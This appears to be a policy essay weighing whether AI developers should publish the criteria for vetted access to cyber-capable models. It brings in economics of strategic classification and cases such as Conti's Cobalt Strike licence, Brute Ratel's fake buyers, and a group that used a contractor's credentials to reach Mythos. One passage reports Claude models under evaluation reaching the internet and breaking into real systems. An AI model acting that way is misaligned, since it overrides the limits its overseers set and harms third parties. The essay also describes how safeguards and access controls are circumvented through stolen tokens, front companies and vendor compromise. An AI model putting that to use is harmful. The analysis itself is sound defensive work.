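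One of their examples is a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. Once people know this, anyone can subscribe, and the criterion becomes useless. Grades in software engineering courses remain much more useful after disclosure, because a weak programmer can't easily get good grades without learning the subject, and the employer can ask the university to confirm them.

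A criterion is useful when it costs impostors more to meet than honest applicants. If it costs both the same, it sorts them by budget and is little evidence of their intentions. Suppose a long record of work, confirmed directly by clients, costs an honest firm $2,000 to document and an impostor $60,000 to fabricate. A criminal group that values access at $30,000 will stay away even if it knows exactly what the vetter wants, while an intelligence service that values access at $10 million will pay. Publishing the criterion changes neither decision, because the record costs $60,000 to fabricate whether or not the rule is secret.

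Disclosure can also lead applicants to improve. Cofone and Strandburg describe a borrower who becomes a better credit risk by paying debts on time after learning that lenders consider this. Similarly, a security firm that tightens its account controls to meet a published rule becomes a safer user, though an impostor who does the same remains just as hostile.

Cofone and Strandburg's optimism needs some discounting for access programmes. They write mainly about automated systems that combine many facts in complicated ways, often using records the applicant can't alter. An access programme may have only a few conditions and get much of its evidence from the applicant. Cofone and Strandburg accept that people can easily falsify a résumé, and answer that decision-makers can rely on independent or verified sources, but that works only if the vetter consults them. Adversaries may also be more determined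 than the average borrower. The article quotes the legal scholar William Stuntz on the most dangerous terrorists: "Whatever information they have, they will use."

Cofone and Strandburg are also suspicious of decision-makers who choose secrecy. One with weak criteria has reason to fear gaming, but secrecy also saves it the expense and embarrassment of replacing them. Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which Swire considers separately from security in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A developer that refuses to publish its criteria should at least be able to tell a trusted auditor which criterion would fail if published, how an impostor would exploit it and why a stronger one isn't available.

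### Checks that still work in public

A vetter can also publish a criterion that is easy to fake if it checks the claims often enough. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when such checks should come as a surprise. It compares a school deciding whether to announce what an exam will cover with a police force deciding whether to announce where it will patrol.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that speeding on a stretch of road is worth $20 to a driver, the fine is $100, and police can watch 10 of 100 stretches. If the police hide, the expected fine on any stretch is $10, so drivers speed everywhere. If they announce their positions, drivers at least slow down on those 10 stretches. With 30 patrols, hiding works better, because the expected fine rises to $30 and drivers obey the limit everywhere, while announced patrols would protect only 30 stretches. Lazear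 concludes that secrecy is better when police are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding.

Drivers know the speed limit whether or not the police hide where they will enforce it, so Lazear's argument supports secrecy about checks much more than secrecy about criteria. It also doesn't favour secret checks in every case. If reviewers can verify very few claims and liars lose little if caught, announcing which claims will be verified may work better than hoping that applicants fear an unlikely check.

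When resources are too limited to deter everyone, concentrating them can help. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional periods of heavy surveillance, chosen at random, can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. They consider speeding, drugs and screening for terrorists. An access programme could similarly pick one type of applicant each month for much closer review.

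*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the Jury's game. In earlier models, a lender could do little about facts that applicants could easily fake except give them less weight or ignore them. This paper lets the lender announce how often it will check each fact and what happens to applicants it catches. Under its simplest assumptions, an applicant compares the cost of qualifying honestly with the cost of faking plus the expected loss from being caught (the chance of being caught times the loss if caught).

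In their example, an applicant loses 0.6 units by earning a credential or 0.2 by misreporting assets, plus another 2 if caught lying. With a 5% chance of detection, the risk adds 0.1 and the expected loss from lying is 0.3, so lying is the better option. With a 40% chance, the risk adds 0.8 and the expected loss is 1.0, so telling applicants about the checks leads them to earn the credential instead.

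An impostor can't choose to qualify honestly, so the checks have to make the whole attempt unprofitable. Applying their condition to the ten-signal example shows how secrecy and detection can substitute for each other. Suppose access is worth $100,000 to the impostor, who loses only that access if caught. With a public rule, faking the signals costs $20,000 and leaves $80,000 to gain, so the vetter needs an 80% chance of detection to deter the attempt. With a hidden rule, faking them costs $44,000, and the vetter needs a 56% chance. If being caught cost the impostor another $100,000, a 40% chance of detection would be enough even with the public rule. For an intelligence service that values access at $10 million and fears no penalty beyond losing it, the vetter would need more than a 99% chance under either rule.

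Random reviews after admission are particularly hard to defeat by reading the rules. Suppose a developer announces that it reviews 20% of accounts each month and that reviewers recognise half of the hostile accounts they examine. A hostile account then has a 10% chance of exposure each month, so the developer catches about 47% of them within six months (1 − 0.9⁶). An impostor who knows the 20% figure still can't predict whose account will be reviewed next. The monthly draw is the part of vetting most like a cipher's key, because the developer can keep it secret, change it every month and calculate the odds of escaping it.

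The 47% figure depends on each review being a fresh chance to recognise the impostor. If half of the hostile accounts are obvious to any reviewer and the other half fool every reviewer, the developer catches only 37% in six months and can never catch more than half. Using different reviewers and kinds of evidence would help. Keeping the details of the review secret would also help, since an impostor who knew exactly what reviewers look for could prepare for it.

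More reviews also mean more mistakes about honest users. If the developer in this example has 1,000 honest accounts, it carries out 200 reviews of them a month. If 1% of those reviews end in a wrongful suspension, two honest users lose access every month. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when the harm from such false accusations is counted, the best level of checking is the lowest one that deters faking. They also find that a company that doesn't bear this harm will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare would choose milder penalties and more checks. A developer loses almost nothing by permanently closing an account, but a hospital that loses its account by mistake may be left with unpatched systems.

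## What happened when criminals sought vetted hacking tools

Security companies have sold dual-use software for years, so there is some record of what criminals do when a seller asks them to prove they are legitimate. The closest match to a restricted AI model is an attack-simulation tool, which penetration testers use inside a client's network to act as a real intruder would, running commands on one machine and then moving to the next. Criminals want the same functions, so the makers of two popular tools, Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, check customers before selling to them.

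Criminals obtained both tools, mostly in ways that secret criteria would not have prevented, such as through a paid middleman, a customer's disloyal employee or stolen copies. In the one exception, former members of a ransomware gang reportedly invented companies to pass the check, which is much closer to what defenders of secrecy fear.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because customers install these hacking tools on their own computers, so anyone who copies the files and disables the licence check can pass them on. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers send requests to a model on servers they don't control and never receive a copy of the model.

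### Conti's Cobalt Strike licence

Conti was a ransomware gang with between 65 and just over 100 members. When it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of its internal chats. The news site Krebs on Security (2022) found in the chats that Conti had spent months in 2021 trying to obtain a valid licence for Cobalt Strike, which its maker sold only to vetted partners.

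The Conti gang spent $60,000 to get a licence for a hacking tool sold to vetted buyers. About half seems to have paid for the licence itself, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it on the gang's behalf, so the seller was vetting a real business.

In the hypothetical ten-signal example, hiding the rule added $24,000 to $30,000 to an impostor's costs. Conti actually paid about $30,000 to have a genuine company buy the tool rather than pose as a customer itself. Secret criteria would probably not have raised that fee much, because a genuine company already has most of the signals a seller might look for. The seller would have had a better chance of catching the purchase by asking what the company needed the tool for, or by watching where the tool turned up afterwards.

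The gang could easily afford the licence project. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Conti's 2021 revenue was at least $180 million, or 3,000 times what the project cost. Conti was also used to buying from legitimate suppliers, and budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus products, partly to test whether they detected its malware. The months of delay may have hurt the gang more than the expense, but it is unclear how much of the delay the vetting caused.

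Conti could have had a version of Cobalt Strike for free. Its source code had appeared on GitHub in November 2020, according to Thomas in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, and ransomware groups and state-backed hackers adopted the tool widely after that. Conti's reasons for paying anyway are not public, but a licensed copy would normally come with updates, and antivirus companies were working hard to detect Cobalt Strike. If Conti paid for those reasons, criminals may still try to get into a vetted programme when the free substitute is worse.

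Revoking a licence could not disable the stolen copies. In June 2024, almost four years after the leak, a police operation coordinated by Europol notified hosting companies of 690 internet addresses connected with unlicensed copies. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses were offline.

### Brute Ratel and the fake companies

Chetan Nayak, who used to carry out simulated attacks for the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, created Brute Ratel. Nayak released it in 2020 as an alternative to Cobalt Strike, according to Vumetric's *Ransomware gangs, APT groups ditch Cobalt Strike for Brute Ratel* (2022). A licence cost $2,500 per user per year, and IT World Canada reported that buyers had to verify a business email address before receiving the licence.

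In July 2022 researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that hackers were using Brute Ratel, a tool its developer sold only to verified businesses, and that almost no security product flagged it as malicious. They suspected a Russian state group in some of the attacks. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* relays two explanations of how criminals and spies were getting Brute Ratel.

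Nayak blamed a customer's aggrieved employee for leaking the licence used in those attacks. The code that Brute Ratel plants on a target machine can be traced to a licence holder, so Nayak could identify and revoke the licence. This explanation suits a developer, since it blames a customer rather than the developer's own checks, but the traceable licence makes it credible. The customer had already passed the check, so hiding the criteria would have made no difference.

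Vitali Kremez, who ran the threat-intelligence company AdvIntel, said former Conti members "create fake US companies which are used as part of the verification process". In at least one case they had obtained the tool.

If Kremez was right, the criminals worked out what the seller wanted to see and built it, as defenders of secrecy predict. But they hardly needed a published rule to do so. Buyers can easily guess that a maker of penetration-testing software prefers to sell to companies, and they find out about the email check when they try to buy the product. The requirement was also very easy to meet. Client references that the seller confirmed by telephone would have been harder to fake, whether or not the criminals knew about the requirement in advance. Anthropic's current rules for testing firms already require much more than Brute Ratel's email check did.

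The evidence for the fake companies is weaker than the number of articles about them suggests. SC Media, IT World Canada and the security company SOCRadar all repeat what Kremez told one news site, BleepingComputer, and Thomas mentions the fake firms only as something others had reported. The articles don't name the companies or establish how many existed or how many the seller turned away. AdvIntel tracked such gangs for a living, which gave it good sources but also a reason to publicise its findings. Conti's chats give Kremez's account some support because they show the same gang deceiving another seller a year earlier, though with the help of a real company.

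Until September 2022, Nayak could revoke a customer's Brute Ratel licence after discovering fraud. That month someone uploaded a valid copy of the tool to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware. A Russian-speaking group removed the licence check, and the cracked version spread from private chat groups to the main crime forums. People who downloaded it there did not have to apply for a licence, and Nayak could not revoke their access.

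Revoking licences in 2022 did not stop criminals from using Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel. In The DFIR Report's *Fake Zoom Ends in BlackSuit Ransomware* (2025), intruders installed both tools on a victim's network before encrypting its Windows machines. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes another intrusion, lasting nearly two months, in which both were used. Two intrusions are too few to establish how common such use is.

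Revoking access should work better for AI models, because their users have no file to crack. Criminals can still steal working logins, though, and they already trade in them.

### The market in AI accounts

Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that stolen and fraudulently registered AI accounts sell for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Many buyers want a discount, and others live in China, where the American developers do not offer their models.

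Some of the supply comes from malware. In August 2026, criminals gave away data from 5,871 infected computers as a free sample. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* found that the data included 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working API keys for other AI services. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may get into the account without a password or a second login step. Victims often learn of a theft from the bill, which for one organisation came to nearly $1 million.

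Other sellers register accounts themselves. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that pooled accounts carrying $100 in promotional credit and resold access to them to nearly 900 customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar methods among spies. One group linked to China tried to use software that automatically registers premium accounts and passes text-message verification. Another used tools for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

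Stricter identity checks make mass registration harder, and in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new users for a government ID and a live selfie. But the grey market can get around these checks too. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes "account farms" and the exploitation of people who provide biometric data. Someone paid to show their real face and ID will pass however little the developer has published. The selfie requirement can't be kept secret anyway, because every applicant who reaches that step finds out about it.

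None of these investigations documents the sale of an account with restricted cyber access. The resellers Okta named offered generally available models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and a version of OpenAI's Codex. Google's "premium" accounts were paid subscriptions that any customer could buy. Okta counted the 561 stolen tokens by provider, not by what each account could do, so they may or may not include a vetted tester's login. These sales show that a market exists where someone could sell restricted access, but they are not evidence that anyone has.

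Even an advertisement for such an account would be weak evidence, because sellers in this market cheat their customers. One vendor offered Okta's researchers a "created" account with an AI video service for $40. The offer was a ruse, and a crime forum had already banned the vendor for fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude while secretly passing customers' requests to a different model. To confirm a sale of restricted access, an investigator would need to see the account complete work that the public model refuses.

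The thefts do show the value of some rules that developers publish, and knowing these rules doesn't help thieves much. Anthropic found that criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That key would have stopped working within a week under the requirement that vetted users replace their keys at least every seven days. Passkeys are a type of login that is hard to steal or register in bulk, and Okta has not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks.

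### Attempts to reach the restricted models

The best public evidence on abuse of the 2026 models also comes from Anthropic, which investigated misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The spies and criminals it caught used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

This is encouraging, but Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards and can only report what it noticed. If it had a 50% chance of recognising any one hostile account, it would miss three out of three one time in eight. The investigation also ended before the Cyber Verification Program reopened in October. The finding is about particular models, so it would not cover a vetted user who misused a version of Opus with reduced restrictions.

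Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Its clearest example is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's API keys, then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

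According to Anthropic, this group looked for companies whose access it could steal rather than posing as a qualified customer. It sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data it took from one earlier victim, so it could probably have paid for a front company. It may have thought theft would be quicker, or it may have submitted false applications that nobody has linked to it.

Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train its own model on Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems, but Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to two less capable models, Claude Opus 4.6 and one from another American company, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Restrictions on one model may redirect an adversary more often than they stop it, though here they did keep Zhipu from the model it wanted most.

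Front companies have also appeared in the AI market. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to it. The shell company sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that MiniMax could collect the conversations and train on them. A company able to do this could presumably also produce a registration certificate to apply for a cyber programme, though MiniMax was not applying for one.

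Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview in April, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used a contractor's credentials. Like the partners who leaked Microsoft's advance warnings about software flaws, they did not need to deceive a vetter. By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that an impostor passed the vetting for Anthropic's or OpenAI's cyber programme and then used the access in an attack.

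### The cases compared

| Case | Were the criteria public? | How did the adversary get access? | Would hiding the criteria have prevented it? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti's Cobalt Strike licence, 2021 | It was known that the maker vetted buyers; how much detail it published is unclear | A genuine company bought the licence for the gang | Probably not | Unknown |
| Stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, from 2020 | Made no difference | Leaked source code | No | Police action in 2024 disrupted many servers, but criminal use continued |
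| Brute Ratel's leaked licence, 2022 | Partly: buyers knew they needed a business email address | A customer's employee leaked it | No | The developer revoked the licence |
| Brute Ratel's fake customers, 2022 | Partly, as above | Invented US companies, according to Kremez | Probably not, since the requirement was easy to guess | The developer could revoke any licence he linked to crime; the outcome is unknown |
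| Brute Ratel's cracked copy, 2022 | Made no difference | A group removed the licence check | No | No known end |
| Stolen AI logins and keys, 2026 | Made no difference | Malware and exposed keys | No | Developers and customers shut off those they found; the trade continues |
| Fraudulently registered AI accounts, 2026 | Yes: applicants see each check as they take it | Automated sign-ups and account farms | No | Developers closed accounts; the trade continues |
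| The attempt on an unreleased Claude model, 2026 | There was no public application route | It never did | Does not apply | Every attempt failed |

The table probably understates how often front companies succeed. Conti's purchase came to light only because someone leaked the gang's chats, and Nayak found the leaked licence only after it turned up in attacks. An intelligence service that passed vetting with a convincing front company and then used the tool quietly would not appear in the table. The answers about hiding the criteria are also judgments about what would have happened otherwise, and someone who knew more about how the sellers vetted customers might change one or two of them.

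Cases where secrecy worked would be just as hard to see. A criminal who looked at a programme with hidden rules, decided that applying wasn't worth the trouble and went elsewhere would leave no record either. The table therefore shows only that the criminals who got in, or tried to, seldom had to satisfy unfamiliar criteria, not that secrecy deters nobody.

A fair test would put two groups of impostors through the same checks and show the published rules to only one group. Neither tool's maker is known to have tried this. An AI developer could hire security testers to apply under invented company names, give half of them the full criteria, and compare how many in each group got through and what they spent.

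The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a simpler test of this kind and reported the results in 2007. Its investigators invented companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one in 28 days without visiting the company. Maryland, which issues its own licences, told the investigators that it would inspect their premises first. They knew what the check would be, but had no premises to show and withdrew the application.

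## Contractors, resellers and other intermediaries

Maryland could ask to inspect the premises because it had an applicant to visit, but many people who use a restricted tool never apply for it. They work for an approved organisation, supply it, buy from it or hire it, and the developer may not know they exist. Conti got Cobalt Strike through a genuine company, and a customer's employee leaked Brute Ratel. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

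### The Mythos incident

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's source, who wanted to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal, provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that someone outside the programme could use the model, but the account of how they got in depends more on the source's word.

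According to that story, the forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that member's credentials with details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI, and guessed where to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes the guess more and the contractor less.

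The group used Mythos regularly for harmless tasks and stayed away from cybersecurity work, reportedly to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. CISA was still waiting for access to Mythos, and Tech Brew (2026) contrasted this with the group's access in its headline.

Anthropic said in a statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm in the statement the date, the employee's role, the Mercor connection or the claim about other models. Anthropic told CBS News that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It does not appear to have published the outcome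 of the investigation.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, as saying that if a random Discord group had the model, "it's already been breached by China". This group already had a contractor among its members, so its success is little evidence of what China has managed, though an intelligence service could certainly recruit a contractor.

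Lindner's stronger argument is that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, and every new partner makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200, roughly the number Glasswing had by June. The 0.5% is invented, but the chance rises quickly as partners are added for any similar figure.

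The incident has little bearing on whether to publish admission criteria. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members by invitation, but the contractor had access because it tested models, not because Anthropic had selected it as a defender. The group therefore didn't have to deceive whoever chose the members, so keeping the criteria secret did not stop it and publishing them would not have helped it.

The group did benefit from another kind of secret, leaked details of how Anthropic had set up its systems in the past. Like Swire's covered pit, hiding a model's location offers no protection once an intruder knows the pattern. A developer has good reason to keep such details private but should also assume they will leak.

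### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has had trouble with trusted partners for much longer. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies advance details of flaws in Microsoft products, so that antivirus software and similar tools can block attacks by the time the monthly patches come out. The details sometimes include a working proof of concept. If a member leaks it, attackers can use it against customers who haven't installed the patch.

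Microsoft publishes the conditions for joining MAPP. A member must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft customers, and write its protections in-house. It must also show that it can keep the data safe and disclose any duty it has to report flaws to a third party. It can't make or sell attack tools, which excludes some penetration-testing companies that AI access programmes would welcome. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the conditions as "objective, measurable", though the company keeps sole discretion over membership. Microsoft also publishes the members' names, but the programme's operations and the data it shares are confidential.

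Members have to keep proving their usefulness. They report to Microsoft 10 days after each monthly release, and again after 30 days with a list of the flaws their products now block. This would burden a front company, which would have to do real defensive work every month, but a real security company that also leaks could easily comply.

Microsoft found such a company in 2012. On 13 March it patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), a director at Microsoft, wrote that the details appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP partners. In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified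 DPTech or what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. The public therefore has to rely on Microsoft's account, but Microsoft had little reason to embarrass its own programme without solid evidence.

In the two later cases, leaks were suspected but never proven. In 2021, after attackers broke into many Exchange email servers, Microsoft investigated whether they had used proof-of-concept code that it had sent to some MAPP members. The programme then had about 80 members, roughly 10 of them in China. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft said that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company and that any guilty partner would face consequences. Microsoft is not known to have named any partner as the source of a leak.

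The timing was more suggestive of a leak in 2025. Microsoft told MAPP members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July, a day before the patch came out. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, called a leak by someone in MAPP the "likeliest scenario". Experts who spoke to The Wire China (2025) found it highly unusual that at least three Chinese groups had attacked at once.

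These dates fit a leak, but they also fit a break-in at a member company or attackers finding the flaws themselves. Microsoft has not publicly identified a source.

Microsoft changed the programme anyway in July 2025, limiting the early warnings it gave to companies in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). China is one of them. Since September 2021 it has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to a ministry within two days. Windows Central reported that the affected companies would get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, and only when the patches came out. Microsoft's current rules allow them slightly more notice.

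| MAPP tier | Notice before the patches | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that must report flaws under a mandatory disclosure law |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

The new limits reduce the damage from a leak without requiring Microsoft to find the leaker. In 2025, a partner that received the first warning had 14 days before the patch, compared with six hours under the new limits. But the limits also slow down honest Chinese security companies and leave their customers with less protection.

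The rule about reporting laws also works well when published. A company can't change its country's laws to qualify, though it might try to join through a foreign subsidiary. Microsoft's experience suggests that Anthropic could, with little risk, restore its deleted warning about an applicant's legal environment. Microsoft still discloses only some of its precautions. A spokesman told reporters that it takes steps "both known and confidential" to prevent misuse.

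An AI developer can cut off access to a model within minutes of discovering abuse, whereas Microsoft can't take back a MAPP warning once it has sent it. But any software flaws a partner has already found using the model are as easy to leak as a MAPP warning, and the developer can't recall them either.

### Contractors inside the developer's systems

AI developers hire outside companies to test models, write training material and grade answers. Testers often need a model before its release, and sometimes without its safeguards, because their job is to find out what it can do. A contractor's employee may therefore have more powerful access than an approved customer.

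Contractors can also cause damage by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party test environment and broke into real systems.

The published rules of the Cyber Verification Program do not cover these vendors. A customer with Red Team Access can share it only with members of the team named in its application, and those members must also meet the tier's security requirements. Outsiders can't tell whether the contractor in the Mythos incident had to meet similar conditions, or how many of its staff could access the model.

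Anthropic could publish the minimum security it requires of vendors without naming the vendors or describing their systems. An intruder would learn very little from a rule that evaluators must use phishing-resistant logins. If a contractor turned out to have weaker controls than a bank, customers, insurers and members of Congress could ask why.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many companies rent AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which already run and bill for their computing, instead of buying access directly from the developer. The cloud company then knows the customer but may not know what the developer considers suspicious, and the developer may see only an account number.

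Anthropic deals with this by vetting cloud customers itself. They open an account with Anthropic, apply through its Verification Portal and link their cloud account by running a command that proves they administer it. They can link up to 10 Google Cloud projects or Amazon accounts. An approved organisation can add another account later without a new application, so the set of accounts can grow after the review. People who use Claude through another company's product can also apply, using an enrolment link from that company, but they can't get Specialized Access.

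The developer also needs to see what customers do. Anthropic requires users of Google's Agent Platform to switch on data sharing for each model and location. Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic has therefore closed the programme to most Bedrock customers for now, admitting only those it has exempted from its data-retention rule. OpenAI already offers both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock.

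Resellers are harder to control because the developer may not know about them. OpenAI prohibits resale, embedding Daybreak in another product, and "proxying" (passing other people's requests through an approved account). A proxied request looks to OpenAI as if it came from the approved customer. Determined resellers will ignore the ban, as the operators of the pooled accounts that Okta found presumably ignored similar terms. The ban is still useful because honest companies can see what is prohibited and OpenAI has a clear reason to close an account.

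### Security firms and their clients

Security firms work for clients, so approving one firm could extend access to hundreds of clients the developer has never checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict approved organizations to internal work by default, but they make different exceptions.

Anthropic requires a second approval for each service or product that a firm offers to customers. It divides them into three kinds:

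- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- A constrained product is something the firm has built for defensive work. Customers use it directly but can't steer the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only at the level of Defense Access and requires data retention.
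- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a tool that lets customers write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

A company officer has to sign off on the application, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Serving customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and is grounds for removal.

Under these rules, a penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access because it tests clients' systems, but the approval covers only work on its own systems. It can't use the model for a client until it has been through the second review, which adds a week to the more than two weeks the first review takes. This most affects firms that do only client work.

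An organisation that relies on outside testers can't lend them its access. The testing firm has to apply for its own. This keeps the developer in direct contact with whoever operates the model, and it stops a careless client from admitting a firm that would fail the checks. The rule is more awkward for a small water utility, which has to find a tester that Anthropic has already approved but has no official list to consult.

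OpenAI's written rules are stricter. Its help page limits Daybreak to "approved internal use only", bars any extension to customers or customer-facing work, and refers companies that want to serve customers to its Daybreak Partner Program. But the page also permits work on systems that a user doesn't own if the user has explicit authorisation to test them. A consultant who tests a client's system and hands over a report could reasonably read the page as allowing or forbidding that work. Because the rules are published, the consultant can see the ambiguity and ask about it.

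Neither company vets the client. The security firm has to make sure that the person ordering a test controls the target, and skilled testers can be fooled. In 2018 the US Justice Department said that the criminal group FIN7 had recruited hackers through a sham security company, Combi Security, by presenting the work as legitimate testing. Such a front company could employ qualified people who believe that every target has agreed to be tested. It would then meet any requirement for staff certificates, and interviews with its staff would reveal nothing suspicious.

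A developer could check the firm's assurance, for example by picking a few tests at random and confirming the authorisation directly with each target's owner, using contact details it found independently. Clients might dislike this, because companies often keep such tests confidential even from most of their own staff.

### Borrowed accreditation

A developer also depends on organisations that never use the model. When Anthropic accepts a CREST accreditation or full membership of FIRST as proof that a testing firm is suitable, it relies on the judgement of the body that granted that status. CREST has already reviewed the company's procedures, staffing and data security, and Anthropic could hardly repeat that review for every applicant within two weeks.

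However, these bodies set their criteria for other purposes. CREST tells clients whether a testing company is competent and well run. FIRST helps response teams around the world cooperate during attacks, and it would be less useful if it admitted only American allies. The organisations that can assign CVE entries include Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies that the US telecommunications regulator has designated as threats to national security. The credential alone would not stop either company from getting access, though Anthropic's other checks presumably would.

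Accepting any one of several credentials gives an impostor more chances to be approved by mistake. Suppose each of four accreditors has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular impostor. If their decisions are independent and the impostor applies to all four, the chance that at least one approves it is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Honest firms also benefit from having several options, since few hold every credential, so a developer shouldn't necessarily shorten the list. It could instead give less weight to the accreditors with the weakest checks.

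An accreditor's secrets can leak too. In 2020 notes for passing CREST's exams appeared on GitHub, and CREST investigated. The security company NCC Group acknowledged that the notes included some of its internal training material. Nobody has shown that an unqualified tester used them to gain access to anything dangerous, but a developer that accepts a certificate relies on the secrecy of an exam it doesn't control.

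Accreditation also goes out of date. A firm can lose its status, change owners or replace its staff after a developer has approved it. Anthropic's rules contain no provision for regularly rechecking credentials. An agreement for accreditors to report suspensions would be an easy improvement and would reveal nothing useful to an impostor.

### Whether clients can spot a breach

Publishing the terms for intermediaries lets more people notice when an intermediary breaks them. Suppose a security firm offers a hospital's staff a chat window to a version of Claude with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's public rules show that it has not approved any product of this kind, so the hospital can turn the offer down or report it. If the rules were secret, the hospital would have no reason to suspect the offer.

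This argument is sensible but has little evidence behind it. In the leaks with a known history, the warning came from other sources. Microsoft recognised its own information in public code, Brute Ratel's developer traced a licence, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg about Mythos. Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms come closest to supporting the argument, because Gottheimer objected to them once they were known, but he was objecting to a rule rather than reporting a breach. Publication probably helps more by letting firms read the rules they need to follow, since most want to keep their access.

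The hospital would also need to know whether the firm is approved for client work. There is no full public list, and a firm's own announcement may not specify which tier or service the approval covers. A lookup page could help by letting clients enter a firm's name and the service offered, then see whether the firm is approved to provide it. An attacker could use the page too, but limiting the number of searches would make it hard to copy the whole list.

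### Whether naming partners creates targets

Microsoft has published the names of its MAPP members for years, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had joined its access programme by April. Eight of the 17 are large banks or other financial companies. The list also includes two much smaller security firms, iVerify and SpecterOps, for which the worry that published names give attackers a list of targets is more serious.

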